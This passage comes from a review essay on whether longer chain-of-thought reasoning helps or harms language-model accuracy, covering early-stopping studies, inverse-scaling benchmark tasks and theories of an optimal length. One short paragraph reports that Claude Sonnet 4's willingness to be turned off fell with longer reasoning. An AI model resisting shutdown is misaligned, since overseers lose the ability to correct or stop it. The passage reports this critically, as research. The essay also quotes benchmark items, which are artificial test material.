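The difficulty of the questions does not seem to explain the gap between the two studies. Zhou, Rong and Lin also tested the model on OlympiadBench, a harder set on which its final accuracy was 48.8%. Only 3.8% of chains there had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end, compared with a third of problems for the text-only models on AIME 2025. A more likely reason is how often each study checked the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* checks after every line, which meant hundreds of checks per AIME chain. In a set of 240 chains, Zhou, Rong and Lin found five that lost a right answer when they checked every 1,024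 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256. This explanation is still a guess, because the models and tests also differ.

They also showed that a forced answer can be a poor predictor of a chain's final answer. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a sentence in which the model claims to have made an error and gives a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer right after this sentence, the model was correct only 32% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%). Forcing answers at several points in these chains could therefore have shown the model losing the right answer and then recovering it, even though its final accuracy hardly changed.

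### Which chains are still running

Researchers often plot accuracy at each length for the chains that have not yet finished, and these curves usually fall. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this effect from real changes by following the same chains over time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Over the four intervals in that range, chains that were still running gained a total of 8.5 points, but the chains that finished were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. Five other small models showed the same pattern, except that one, Qwen3.5-2B, improved overall. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, running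 chains gained 7.9 points, but the margin of error included a loss.

*Thinking Past the Answer* reports that the chance of a model still being right falls to about 20% some 100 steps after its first right answer. The same effect may explain this result, because only unusually long chains have 100 further steps, and models write those mostly on questions that are hard for them.

### Stopping rules as evidence

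The simplest rule for stopping a chain early is to stop once its forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping after two such steps shortened the average chain from 17.2 steps to 5.1 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. Accuracy should have risen if models often reason their way out of right answers. The harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, and to 18.4% when the rule waited for five steps.

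They conclude that shortening chains removes wasted text without preventing right answers from being lost. But the size of the rise in lost answers is doubtful. Every forced answer in a shortened chain also appears in the full chain, so accuracy and harmful rate together cannot exceed the 76.6% total for full chains. The reported figures add up to 77.3% with two steps and 82.7% with five. They can be correct only if the shortened chains were not cut from the same full chains.

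Mo and colleagues looked at what such rules cut off. One rule, which waited for twelve successive answers to agree, saved 32% of the tokens but stopped 216 chains on an answer that would later have changed. In 155 of these chains, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In 16, it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other 45 it would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three combined targets for accuracy and savings that they had set in advance.

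Rules that use the model's confidence do better. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, asked for a trial answer whenever the model was about to write a word such as "Wait". If the answer's tokens had an average probability above 95%, they stopped the chain. They report chains 19% to 80% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher. When Mo and colleagues tested this method on their own chains, it used 28% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

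Some of the reported gains probably came from low baseline scores. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained the most of the three models in Yang and colleagues' main comparison, and its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 23.7% to 31.3%. But 23.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and Guan and colleagues measured 51.8% for the same model on the same test. Many of the full-length replies may have ended without a usable answer. If so, stopping early would help by making the model give one.

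Zhou, Rong and Lin used the answer key to stop each held-out MATH-500 chain at its best checkpoint, which gives the largest accuracy gain any stopping rule could achieve on those chains. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, a difference of two chains in each case. Stopping at these checkpoints also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 usable rules they tried on the smaller model both raised accuracy and saved tokens.

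## Tasks built so that longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning may do more harm on some kinds of question than it does on MATH-500. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built sets of questions on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy, such as counting two pieces of fruit in a paragraph full of irrelevant numbers. Accuracy fell in many cases, but not for every model, and for some models it fell only when the model chose how long to reason.

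They tested nine models from 2025: three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1). Six of the 14 authors were in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and three others worked at the company.

### Three ways of varying the length

In the controlled set-up, the instructions before the question gave a thinking budget of up to 16,384 tokens, included a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model in capital letters to use all its thinking tokens. For the OpenAI models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They also ran the Claude and open-weight models with thinking switched off, which was not possible with the OpenAI models. For each budget, they averaged accuracy over all questions and plotted it against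 the average number of reasoning tokens the model actually wrote.

In the natural set-up, the instructions did not mention a budget. The researchers had the model answer each question five times, ranked the five replies by length, and averaged accuracy for each rank. Hassid and colleagues similarly compared short and long attempts at the same question.

The cautioned set-up gave a budget but added that the model didn't need to use all of it.

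The researchers called a trend "inverse" if longer reasoning lowered accuracy by more than two points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

### Counting two fruits

In one question, you have an apple and an orange of unknown varieties. A friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The task is to count the fruits. The answer to every question of this kind is two.

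Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors like this one and another 2,500 with distractors made of Python code. Each set had 500 questions with one distractor, 500 with two, and so on up to five. In one code question, the friend runs `math.factorial(3) // math.gcd(8, 12)` and says it is related to the fruits. The code divides 6 by 4 and rounds down, so a model that uses the result will answer 1.

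In one example, a distractor led Claude Opus 4 to a wrong answer when it reasoned for longer. The question asks how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they came from abroad. A friend adds that you almost certainly have no more than 38 games, and that the number is probably divisible by 2. With thinking switched off, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once in its reasoning but kept returning to the percentages, because it thought such precise numbers might have a deeper meaning. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and below 38.

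Although Opus 4 was instructed not to think, it went through the clues in its visible reply before giving the correct answer, noting that one board game and one video game make two. The count of reasoning tokens misses this short chain of thought, so some of the study's comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning may compare a long chain with a short one.

In the controlled set-up, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% with code distractors. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest fall, from 70% for its shortest replies to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural set-up with five mathematical distractors. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

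| Distractors and set-up | Claude models | OpenAI models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, controlled | All three fell | o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect; o4-mini rose with several distractors | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rose, then levelled off; R1 was erratic |
| Maths, natural | All three fell | o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect; o4-mini fell with several distractors | All three fell, R1 by the most |
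| Code, controlled | All three fell | All three rose | Qwen3-32B fell; QwQ-32B and R1 were stable |
| Code, natural | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell; Sonnet 3.7 was erratic | Mixed; o4-mini fell with three or more distractors | Little change |

Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning lowers the accuracy of most models on these questions. This holds in the natural set-up with mathematical distractors, but in the controlled set-up accuracy clearly fell for only three of the nine models with mathematical distractors and four of the nine with code. The accuracy of all three Claude models fell with both.

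Longer reasoning clearly helped the OpenAI models with code, although they remained less accurate than Opus 4 even after its accuracy fell. With mathematical distractors, o3's accuracy may have stayed stable partly because its reasoning chains were shorter, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge.

### Questions that look like famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that models misjudge a question's difficulty when its wording resembles that of harder questions. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions worded like well-known paradoxes. One gives a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. In the birthday paradox, 50.7% is the chance for a room of 23 people, so the similar wording may lead a model to start solving for n instead.

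Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both the controlled and natural set-ups. Both models often began their replies by noting that the question resembled the paradox, then applied the paradox's solution. In the controlled set-up, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the extra sentences making the puzzle harder to recognise. OpenAI does not show o3's reasoning, so for o3 this explanation rests only on its scores.

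### Predicting grades from students' habits

The second kind of task uses a public dataset of students' daily habits. The model sees a student's stress level, gender and hours of study, sleep, socialising, exercise and other activities, and has to predict the student's grade between 0 and 10. Gema and colleagues used data from 500 students and included zero, eight or 16 examples in the prompt. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

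One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 hours, exercised for nine hours and had moderate stress. His actual grade was 7.3. With no examples in the prompt, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In its longest chain of reasoning, the model inferred that so much exercise and so little sleep must have left him exhausted.

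To investigate such errors, the researchers calculated how strongly each habit correlated with Opus 4's predictions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. The table compares these correlations with those between the habits and the students' actual grades.

| Habit | Actual grades | No examples: thinking off | No examples: 1,024 tokens | No examples: 16,384 tokens | 16 examples: thinking off | 16 examples: 16,384 tokens |
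|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Stress | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Sleep | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Without examples, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep as it reasoned for longer. The correlation between its predictions and the actual grades fell from 0.30 with thinking off to 0.20 at 1,024 tokens and 0.15 at 2,048, then barely changed, reaching 0.14 at 16,384. Most of the harm came from switching thinking on and from the first increase in the budget, although Gema and colleagues describe the model's misjudgement as getting progressively worse.

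They also describe the model as moving from sensible assumptions to misleading features such as sleep and stress. But stress had the second-strongest relationship with grades. The model wrongly assumed that stress lowers grades, while stressed students in this dataset tended to get better grades, perhaps because they studied more.

That is a reasonable assumption without seeing the data, as is the belief that students who sleep more do better. The hours of physical activity are misleading too. In the records that Gema and colleagues print, the five kinds of hours always add up to exactly 24, so "physical activity" looks like the time left over, and nine hours of it may not mean nine hours of exercise. In its longer chains, Opus 4 seems to have applied common sense more thoroughly to a dataset where common sense is a poor guide. If sleep had improved grades in the dataset, the same shift might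 have raised accuracy.

Including examples in the prompt largely solved the problem. With 16 examples, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and the actual grades was 0.64 with thinking off and 0.62 at the largest thinking budget. The models looked for the most similar students among the examples and predicted a similar grade. For a student with a grade of 8.98, Opus 4 predicted 8.7 with thinking off and a closer 8.9 with the largest budget. With examples, only o3-mini's predictions still got worse with longer reasoning.

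Another experiment used misleading examples, from a dataset altered so that students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. When the examples came from one group and the test student from another, the models' predictions were off by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 grade points, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 when both came from the same group. The cross-group error stayed about the same whether the models wrote 100 reasoning tokens or 20,000.

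The other models' results without examples were mixed. In the controlled set-up, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became less accurate, like Opus 4, while Qwen3-32B became more accurate. In the natural set-up, most trends were flat or erratic. R1's results are hard to trust because it sometimes gave the student's ID number as the grade. Gema and colleagues capped such errors at 1,000, but a single one could still outweigh the change of 0.05 that they counted as a trend.

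### Zebra puzzles

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which hobby, sport, flower and so on belongs to each position in a row of people. Gema and colleagues took 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, from the benchmark Big Bench Extra Hard. They estimate that a solver that never backtracks needs about 100 tokens per cell, or about 6,400 for the 64 cells of the largest grid, so the budget of 16,384 tokens should have been enough.

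One puzzle has eight people and asks for the position of the Tennessee Titans supporter. Two clues establish that the squash player, the person who likes fishing and the Titans supporter stand next to each other in that order. The rest of the solution is elimination:

1. Other clues put a cricketer at position 2, an ice hockey player at 3, a soccer player at 4 and a tennis player at 7. The squash player must therefore be at 1, 5 or 6, since the last two positions leave no room for the other two people.
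2. If the squash player were at 1, the Titans supporter would be at 3, but that person supports the Philadelphia Eagles.
3. If the squash player were at 5, the person who likes fishing would be at 6, but that person's hobby is dancing.
4. The squash player is therefore at 6, and the Titans supporter is at 8.

Opus 4's shortest attempt at this puzzle took 6,205 reasoning tokens and reached the right answer. Its longest took 21,774 and gave position 5, which is wrong because it would put the squash player at 3, where the clues place the ice hockey player. The long attempt considered the correct arrangement but rejected it because the person at 6 likes dancing and the person at 7 plays tennis, although a dancer can also play squash and a tennis player can also like fishing. The short attempt similarly confused hobbies with sports but noticed the mistake and corrected it.

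Gema and colleagues found the same contrast more widely. In the shortest attempts the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it tried many arrangements and kept rechecking deductions it had already made. A puzzle with this many linked facts may also be hard for a model to keep track of all at once.

In the natural set-up, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts. The controlled results were much more mixed. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the budget grew. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate with longer reasoning. The results for o3 were mostly noisy, but its accuracy clearly improved on the 8 × 8 puzzles, the only size without misleading clues. Gema and colleagues describe R1's controlled results as a pronounced fall in their main discussion but as flat or noisy in the appendix, so these results are weak evidence in either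 direction.

### Where accuracy did not fall

Gema and colleagues built new questions because longer reasoning made little difference to accuracy on any of four existing sets. They had tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three sets of school-level arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, and on GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with irrelevant information added.

However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these arithmetic problems, fewer than on the fruit questions. When Ghosal and colleagues forced a small model to write nearly 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, its accuracy fell well below its normal level. Longer reasoning may have seemed harmless on arithmetic here partly because the models reasoned only briefly, even when told to use a large budget.

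The comparison with GSM-IC also shows that irrelevant information alone isn't enough to cause the fall in accuracy. Gema and colleagues kept only GSM-IC's most confusing questions, in which the irrelevant sentence is on the same topic and includes a plausible number. But those sentences are easy to understand and no harder than the question, whereas the fruit questions surround a trivial problem with material that looks much harder.

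Accuracy on the fruit questions was nearly perfect at all reasoning lengths with three other kinds of distractor, and the largest drop was about two points. One kind made claims about AI models, for instance that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items. Another described cognitive biases, and the third raised philosophical doubts about what an apple is. The distractors that substantially lowered accuracy were maths and code, which give the model something to calculate.

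They also ran the same three models on the tasks that won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference:

- In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly, without fixing it. All three models improved with longer reasoning.
- In Redefine, the question gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for instance by setting π to 462. Sonnet 4 improved, and the OpenAI models were stable.
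- In Memo Trap, the model has to finish a well-known phrase in an unusual way. The OpenAI models improved. Sonnet 4 did worse once it started to reason at length, but further reasoning did not lower its score any more.
- In the other six, accuracy mostly stayed flat, often at a level close to perfect.

Reasoning can correct a model's wrong first answer in tasks such as Resisting Correction and Redefine, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct first answer in the fruit questions. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the effect of longer reasoning depends on how good the first answer is.

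### Does confusion cause the length?

The natural set-up cannot rule out that a model writes more and answers wrongly because it is confused, as in the earlier example of lost runs.

The controlled set-up largely avoids this problem because the researchers chose each budget before the model started. Confused attempts may still be longer than others within one budget, but each point on the graph averages all the attempts at that budget. Confusion therefore cannot explain why accuracy is lower at 16,384 tokens than at 1,024.

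Comparing the two set-ups suggests that confusion explains a good part of the natural results, since a model that gets lost tends to reason for longer and answer wrongly. With mathematical distractors, all three open-weight models were less accurate in their longer natural attempts, but none became clearly less accurate when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, and two improved. On zebra puzzles, accuracy fell with length for all nine models in the natural set-up, while several improved in the controlled one. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that models overthink more when they manage their own reasoning, and that a budget may discourage aimless exploration. Both explanations fit the scores, but confusion is the simpler one because it doesn't assume that setting a budget has an effect of its own.

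The drop in the Claude models' accuracy on the fruit questions is the best evidence that longer reasoning itself can cause errors. With mathematical distractors, accuracy fell in all three set-ups and for all three models. The grades task is weaker evidence because the clearest drops in controlled tests were limited to a few models, and giving the models examples largely removed them.

Even in the controlled set-up, the researchers changed the length of the reasoning only indirectly, by asking for more or less of it. All the models wrote more when asked for more, but not in proportion, and different models wrote very different amounts for the same request. This is a minor problem because the graphs use the number of tokens the models wrote.

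The wording of the request matters more. Telling a model to "ultrathink" and use every token suggests that the question is difficult, which may lead the model to reject the obvious answer, apart from any effect of the number of tokens. Similarly, when Opus 4 settled on 26 games, it cited the instruction to "calculate" as a sign that the question was about more than counting.

The cautioned set-up partly tests this by removing the pressure to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the fruit questions with mathematical distractors, so the effect can occur without an order to use every token. But Opus 4 lost less accuracy with code distractors, and both Claude 4 models did less badly on the grades task. These smaller losses may come from the gentler wording or from shorter chains. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking for the same long chain with and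 without any hint that the question is hard.

### Did the choice of tasks produce the result?

Gema and colleagues designed the fruit questions to exploit a suspected weakness, so a fall in accuracy on them is weak evidence of how often extra reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The answer is always two, so a model that ignores everything except the first sentence would score 100%. The set has no matching questions in which the extra information matters, such as one where a friend gives you three more apples. Such questions would measure how much accuracy a model gains from considering every detail, which Gema and colleagues describe as possibly desirable. Some of the wording is also misleading, since in the code questions the friend says that the code is related to the fruits.

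The effects were weaker on tasks that the researchers did not write. Longer reasoning budgets had mixed effects on the zebra puzzles, which came from an existing benchmark. For the grades, which came from an existing dataset, the trends varied by model and mostly disappeared when the models were given examples.

Although the tasks were chosen deliberately, a drop of ten or more points is far larger than chance would produce with 2,500 questions of each kind. For some models, asking for more reasoning therefore lowers accuracy on some simple questions, which refutes the claim that longer reasoning always helps. Gema and colleagues say the tasks are meant to isolate specific faults. They accept that the questions are artificial but think that real situations with more complicated interactions could be worse. Real prompts often contain irrelevant material, such as loosely related documents returned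 by a search tool.

With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. This result concerns stated preferences rather than accuracy, and it is also a selected example, because most other models and safety questions showed flat or noisy trends.

Developers have since replaced all nine models with newer ones, and the models in this study differed too much from one another to assume that its results apply to their successors. Even within the Claude family, one mathematical distractor lowered Sonnet 3.7's accuracy, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy only with several. Testing newer models on the same questions wouldn't fully settle whether the results still hold. Gema and colleagues published the questions with an identifying string that developers can use to keep them out of training data, but a model could still have learned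 from discussions of the apple-and-orange question. A better test would use new questions with the same structure, including some where the extra information does change the answer.

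## Theories of a best reasoning length

Theories of a best reasoning length try to explain why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Theorists mostly attribute the rise to the computations that written steps make possible for a transformer. They disagree about the fall, which some attribute to errors that accumulate from step to step and others to the limits of attention.

### What written steps make possible

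In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal asked in 2023 which problems a transformer could solve if its parameters had the best possible values. They assumed a fixed number of layers, and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If such a network answers at once, there are patterns it cannot check even though a machine with a fixed number of states could check them in a single pass through the text. (This depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.) What the network gains from writing tokens first depends on how many it may write:

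- If the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length, the network gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the network can check every pattern of this kind.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the network can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

The second and third results also require a small change to the way the network rescales its internal states.

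*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, assumes a stricter limit, in which each number inside the network has a fixed number of bits. If it answers at once, this kind of network cannot tell whether a long row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With room to write, it can keep track by putting "odd" or "even" after each digit, because each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit. More generally, a network that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can, by writing the output of one gate at a time. The network may need different parameters for each input length, and its internal vectors have to grow slowly with the input.

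In both proofs, a token helps because it records a result that later passes need. Neither theorem applies to a row of identical dots, since the dots record no results. The dots in the 3SUM experiments helped by adding parallel computation.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They also don't account for mistakes. A network allowed to write more tokens can do at least as much as before, so the theorems don't predict that accuracy will fall as reasoning gets longer.

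### Mistakes that build up over the steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the fall by adding mistakes to the picture. Their model task is a long sum, which the language model can work out in a few large steps or many small ones. Small steps are easier, but each one is another chance to go wrong, and one mistake anywhere makes the final answer wrong. If the sum has T additions and the chain has N steps, accuracy is:

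A(N) = α × [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ

Here σ is the chance of miswriting a step's sub-problem, for instance by copying a number wrongly, and E is the chance of solving it incorrectly. The factor α does not depend on N.

In the simplest version, σ = T/C, where C is the largest task that the model's training prepared it for, and E = T/(NM), where M stands for the model's ability. Accuracy then rises and falls with N, and the best number of steps is:

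N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1))

Z is the number below −1 that satisfies Z × e^Z = −(1 − T/C)/e. The best number of steps falls as the model's ability grows. It rises with the size of the task, but less than proportionally, so the best chain for a larger task also does more work in each step.

In this simple version, if each of N steps fails with probability T/(NM), the expected number of wrong sub-answers is T/M regardless of N. Splitting the task helps only because longer chains more often contain two or more errors, which leaves slightly more chains with none. The benefit is tiny when accuracy is high. By this formula, a model that is right 96% of the time with five steps would be right at least 95.9% of the time with one.

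The trade-off is stronger if the chance of a miscalculation in each step falls faster than the size of the step. Suppose a task of size 10 is split into N equal steps. Each step has a fixed 2% chance of a slip and a 0.04 × (10/N)² chance of a miscalculation, so halving the work in a step divides the chance of a miscalculation by four.

| Steps | Miscalculation in one step | No miscalculation in the chain | No slip in the chain | Accuracy |
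|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 90% | 38% |
| 10 | 4% | 66% | 82% | 54% |
| 14 | 2% | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 90% | 45% | 40% |

Accuracy peaks at 14 steps, but any length between 10 and 20 steps scores within three points of the best, so an experiment would need many questions to locate the peak. If the task is twice as large, the best length is about 29 steps and accuracy there is only 32%. If a stronger model miscalculates a quarter as often on the original task, its best length is seven steps and it scores 75%.

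Wu and colleagues also treat a more general case, in which they assume only that the chance of a wrong sub-answer falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, and that each added step reduces it by less. Accuracy still goes to zero for very long chains. However, they prove only a lower bound on the best length. This bound rises with difficulty and falls with ability, but the best length itself need not do the same.

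Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy must eventually fall in very long chains because they assume that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. They do not model checking and backtracking separately, and treat them as further ways of dividing up a task. But a step that rereads earlier work can correct a mistake, as when s1-32B recounted the letters in "raspberry". If later steps correct mistakes often enough, a longer chain need not be less accurate.

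In this theory, the fall in accuracy depends on the content of the tokens. An error lowers accuracy because it puts a wrong number into the text, and later steps build on that number. Dots contain no sub-problems or sub-answers, so the formula does not predict that a row of them would lower accuracy.

### Tests on sums and on competition problems

Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks with five to nine layers on sums of 12 to 80 additions, keeping only the last digit of each result. A special token before the solution set the number of additions per step, from one to 12. With one addition per step, the solution to 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)) is 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0, 5 + 0 = 5. With two, it is (2 + 1) + 3 = 6, 5 + (4 + 6) = 5.

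As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. The peak moved to longer chains for longer sums and to shorter chains for networks with more layers, as the theory predicts. A six-layer network trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer network trained on a mixture of lengths. These are the cleanest tests of any theory in this section, because the experimenters chose the length and the extra steps helped solve the problem. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about a reasoning model that has already solved the problem and keeps checking its answer.

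In another test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to further train a network that had learned from an equal mixture of lengths. They trained it on sums with 24 additions and rewarded only correct answers. The network shifted toward five-step solutions, which had the highest accuracy, 96%. Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of training, with small enough updates, settles on whichever length is most often right. The proof holds whatever causes the peak in accuracy, so the result does not show that accumulated mistakes cause it.

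To see whether ordinary models behave the same way, the researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 30 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Each model answered each problem 60 times. The prompts contained worked examples at three levels of complexity so that the solutions would vary in length, and each line of a solution counted as a step. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to four for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 percentage points higher at the best length than at the longest.

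This evidence is weaker than the evidence from sums, because each model still determined how many steps it wrote and may have written long solutions when it could not solve the problem. The best length is also the one with the highest of several noisy scores.

The same problem affects the finding that harder questions have longer best lengths. Wu and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of wrong answers in the same 60 attempts. Difficulty's correlation with the best length was between 0.30 and 0.47 for two Qwen and two Llama models on MATH. Some of that correlation could be due to chance, because when a model rarely solves a question, the "best" length depends on the lengths of a few correct answers.

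### Narrowing down the possible answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as choosing one of m possible answers. A model makes more errors as m grows, partly because it has seen fewer training examples of each answer and partly because the answers are harder to tell apart. They estimate the error as proportional to m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent directions in which the model's representation of its input varies.

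A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several smaller ones, whose errors add up. If a choice among M options has an error of M^(2/d), and d = 3 as in one illustration, choosing directly among 1,000 answers has an error of 1000^(2/3) = 100 units. Choosing the answer one digit at a time takes three choices among ten, with a total error of 3 × 10^(2/3), or about 14 units. Ten yes-or-no choices total about 16. The error is smallest, at about 12.5 units, with e^(d/2) options per choice, here about 4.5, which takes just under five steps. Adding more steps increases the error.

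In this theory, reasoning does harm when there are few possible answers. With four answers and d = 3, a direct choice has an error of 2.5 units, compared with 3.2 for two yes-or-no choices. Taken literally, the theory predicts that reasoning lowers scores on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have four options. But in the experiments of Guan and colleagues, reasoning raised average accuracy there from 37% to 63%, probably because most steps in a physics derivation produce quantities that the answer depends on without ruling out any options. The calculation assumes that every chain leads to a different answer, which is far from true of such questions.

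The evidence for the theory concerns its premises. Nadgir and colleagues found that an image classifier's error grew as a power of the number of classes when similar images shared a class, but hardly changed when they grouped the classes at random. They also found that Qwen3-32B's uncertainty about the next token was about a tenth as high on worked solutions to GSM8K problems as on ordinary prose. When the model had to answer at once, its uncertainty was about the same as on prose. Each step is therefore easier to predict than an immediate answer, but this does not show that accuracy peaks at a particular number of steps.

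Here too, accuracy falls because of what the model writes, since an error means writing the wrong option and continuing from it. A filler dot is a step with only one option, so the model can't choose wrongly, but the formula still adds one unit of error for it. The theory in this form therefore doesn't apply to filler.

### Planning and calculating

Chen and colleagues proposed a theory of reasoning limits in 2024, before most of the work on overthinking. They define a model's reasoning boundary for a task as the greatest difficulty at which it reaches a given accuracy. They call questions completely feasible if the model scores above 90% on them, completely infeasible if it scores below 10%, and partly feasible otherwise. GPT-3.5-Turbo was over 90% accurate at multiplication when the product was at most 220,000, and under 10% accurate when it exceeded two million. When it planned solutions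 in ordinary language, it succeeded over 90% of the time on problems with fewer than two steps and under 10% of the time on those with more than four.

A maths word problem needs both skills. If B(c) is the boundary for calculating and B(p) the boundary for planning, the combined boundary is:

B = 1 / [N₁/(B(c) − b₁) + N₂/(B(p) − b₂)]

N₁, N₂, b₁ and b₂ are constants that depend on the task. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so the weaker skill limits the total. It implies a best number of steps because splitting a problem more finely makes each calculation easier but gives the model a longer plan to get right. The paper uses this to explain the rise and fall in accuracy it found when steps were added to worked examples.

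The formula also predicts that if a calculator makes B(c) infinite, only planning limits the model. On BigGSM, a set of maths problems with larger numbers and longer solutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 57.0% with a chain of thought, 71.6% with tools and 78.3% when it wrote a program. Chen and colleagues attribute the program's higher score to code being a clearer language for plans than English. Their formula fitted the measured boundaries closely, but its four adjustable constants make a close fit easier to get.

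Planning and calculation errors both appear in what the model writes, so this theory also attributes the fall in accuracy to the content of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues argue that a long chain fails because one of its many steps goes wrong, while Chen and colleagues argue that it fails because the plan has become too long for the model to construct.

### Reasoning as a search with noise

Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, compare reasoning to training a neural network. Training gradually changes the network's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network is. In their analogy, each reasoning step moves the model to a new state, and the loss depends on how many steps separate that state from the nearest correct solution. They argue that language offers so many ways to express a thought that the possible states lie close enough together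 for the mathematics of continuous movement to apply.

In Gan and colleagues' theory, each reasoning step has some randomness, like a step in training. They derive that the scale of this noise is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so doubling a chain's length halves the noise. A short chain is then too erratic to settle on a solution. They compare this to underfitting, where a network has learned too little from its data. They compare a very long chain to overfitting, where a network fits the details of its training data and does worse on new cases. Some researchers have found that networks trained with very little noise generalise less well, and Gan and colleagues apply this idea to reasoning.

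The analogy is hard to check because Gan and colleagues define a step by its meaning, using an abstract function that maps text to thoughts, and they describe their definitions as theoretical tools that nobody could compute. As support, they present experiments in which chain length converges during reinforcement learning. But as with the sums, training that rewards correct answers should move chain length towards the best length under any theory that has one.

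Gan and colleagues' claim that longer reasoning is less noisy also seems to conflict with the variance model of Ghosal and colleagues, in which more thinking makes answers more random. The two claims concern different quantities, the noise along a single path and the spread of final answers. But Ghosal and colleagues measured the spread, and it grew with length in their forced chains, so Gan and colleagues would have to explain how less noisy reasoning led to more varied answers.

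In this theory, a step is a unit of meaning, so filler or a wordier phrasing does not add steps. Length is therefore the number of steps, and the number of tokens matters only indirectly.

### Attention that weakens as the text grows

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a cause that depends less on the content of the tokens. They consider tasks in which a model must track an exact state through a series of operations, such as the order of a row of items as it swaps neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the number of moves in its shortest solution. Turning 3 1 2 into 1 2 3 has a depth of two, because a solver must swap the first two items to get 1 3 2 and then swap the last two. They tested 12 models on puzzles with 8 to 16 items and depths of up to 60.

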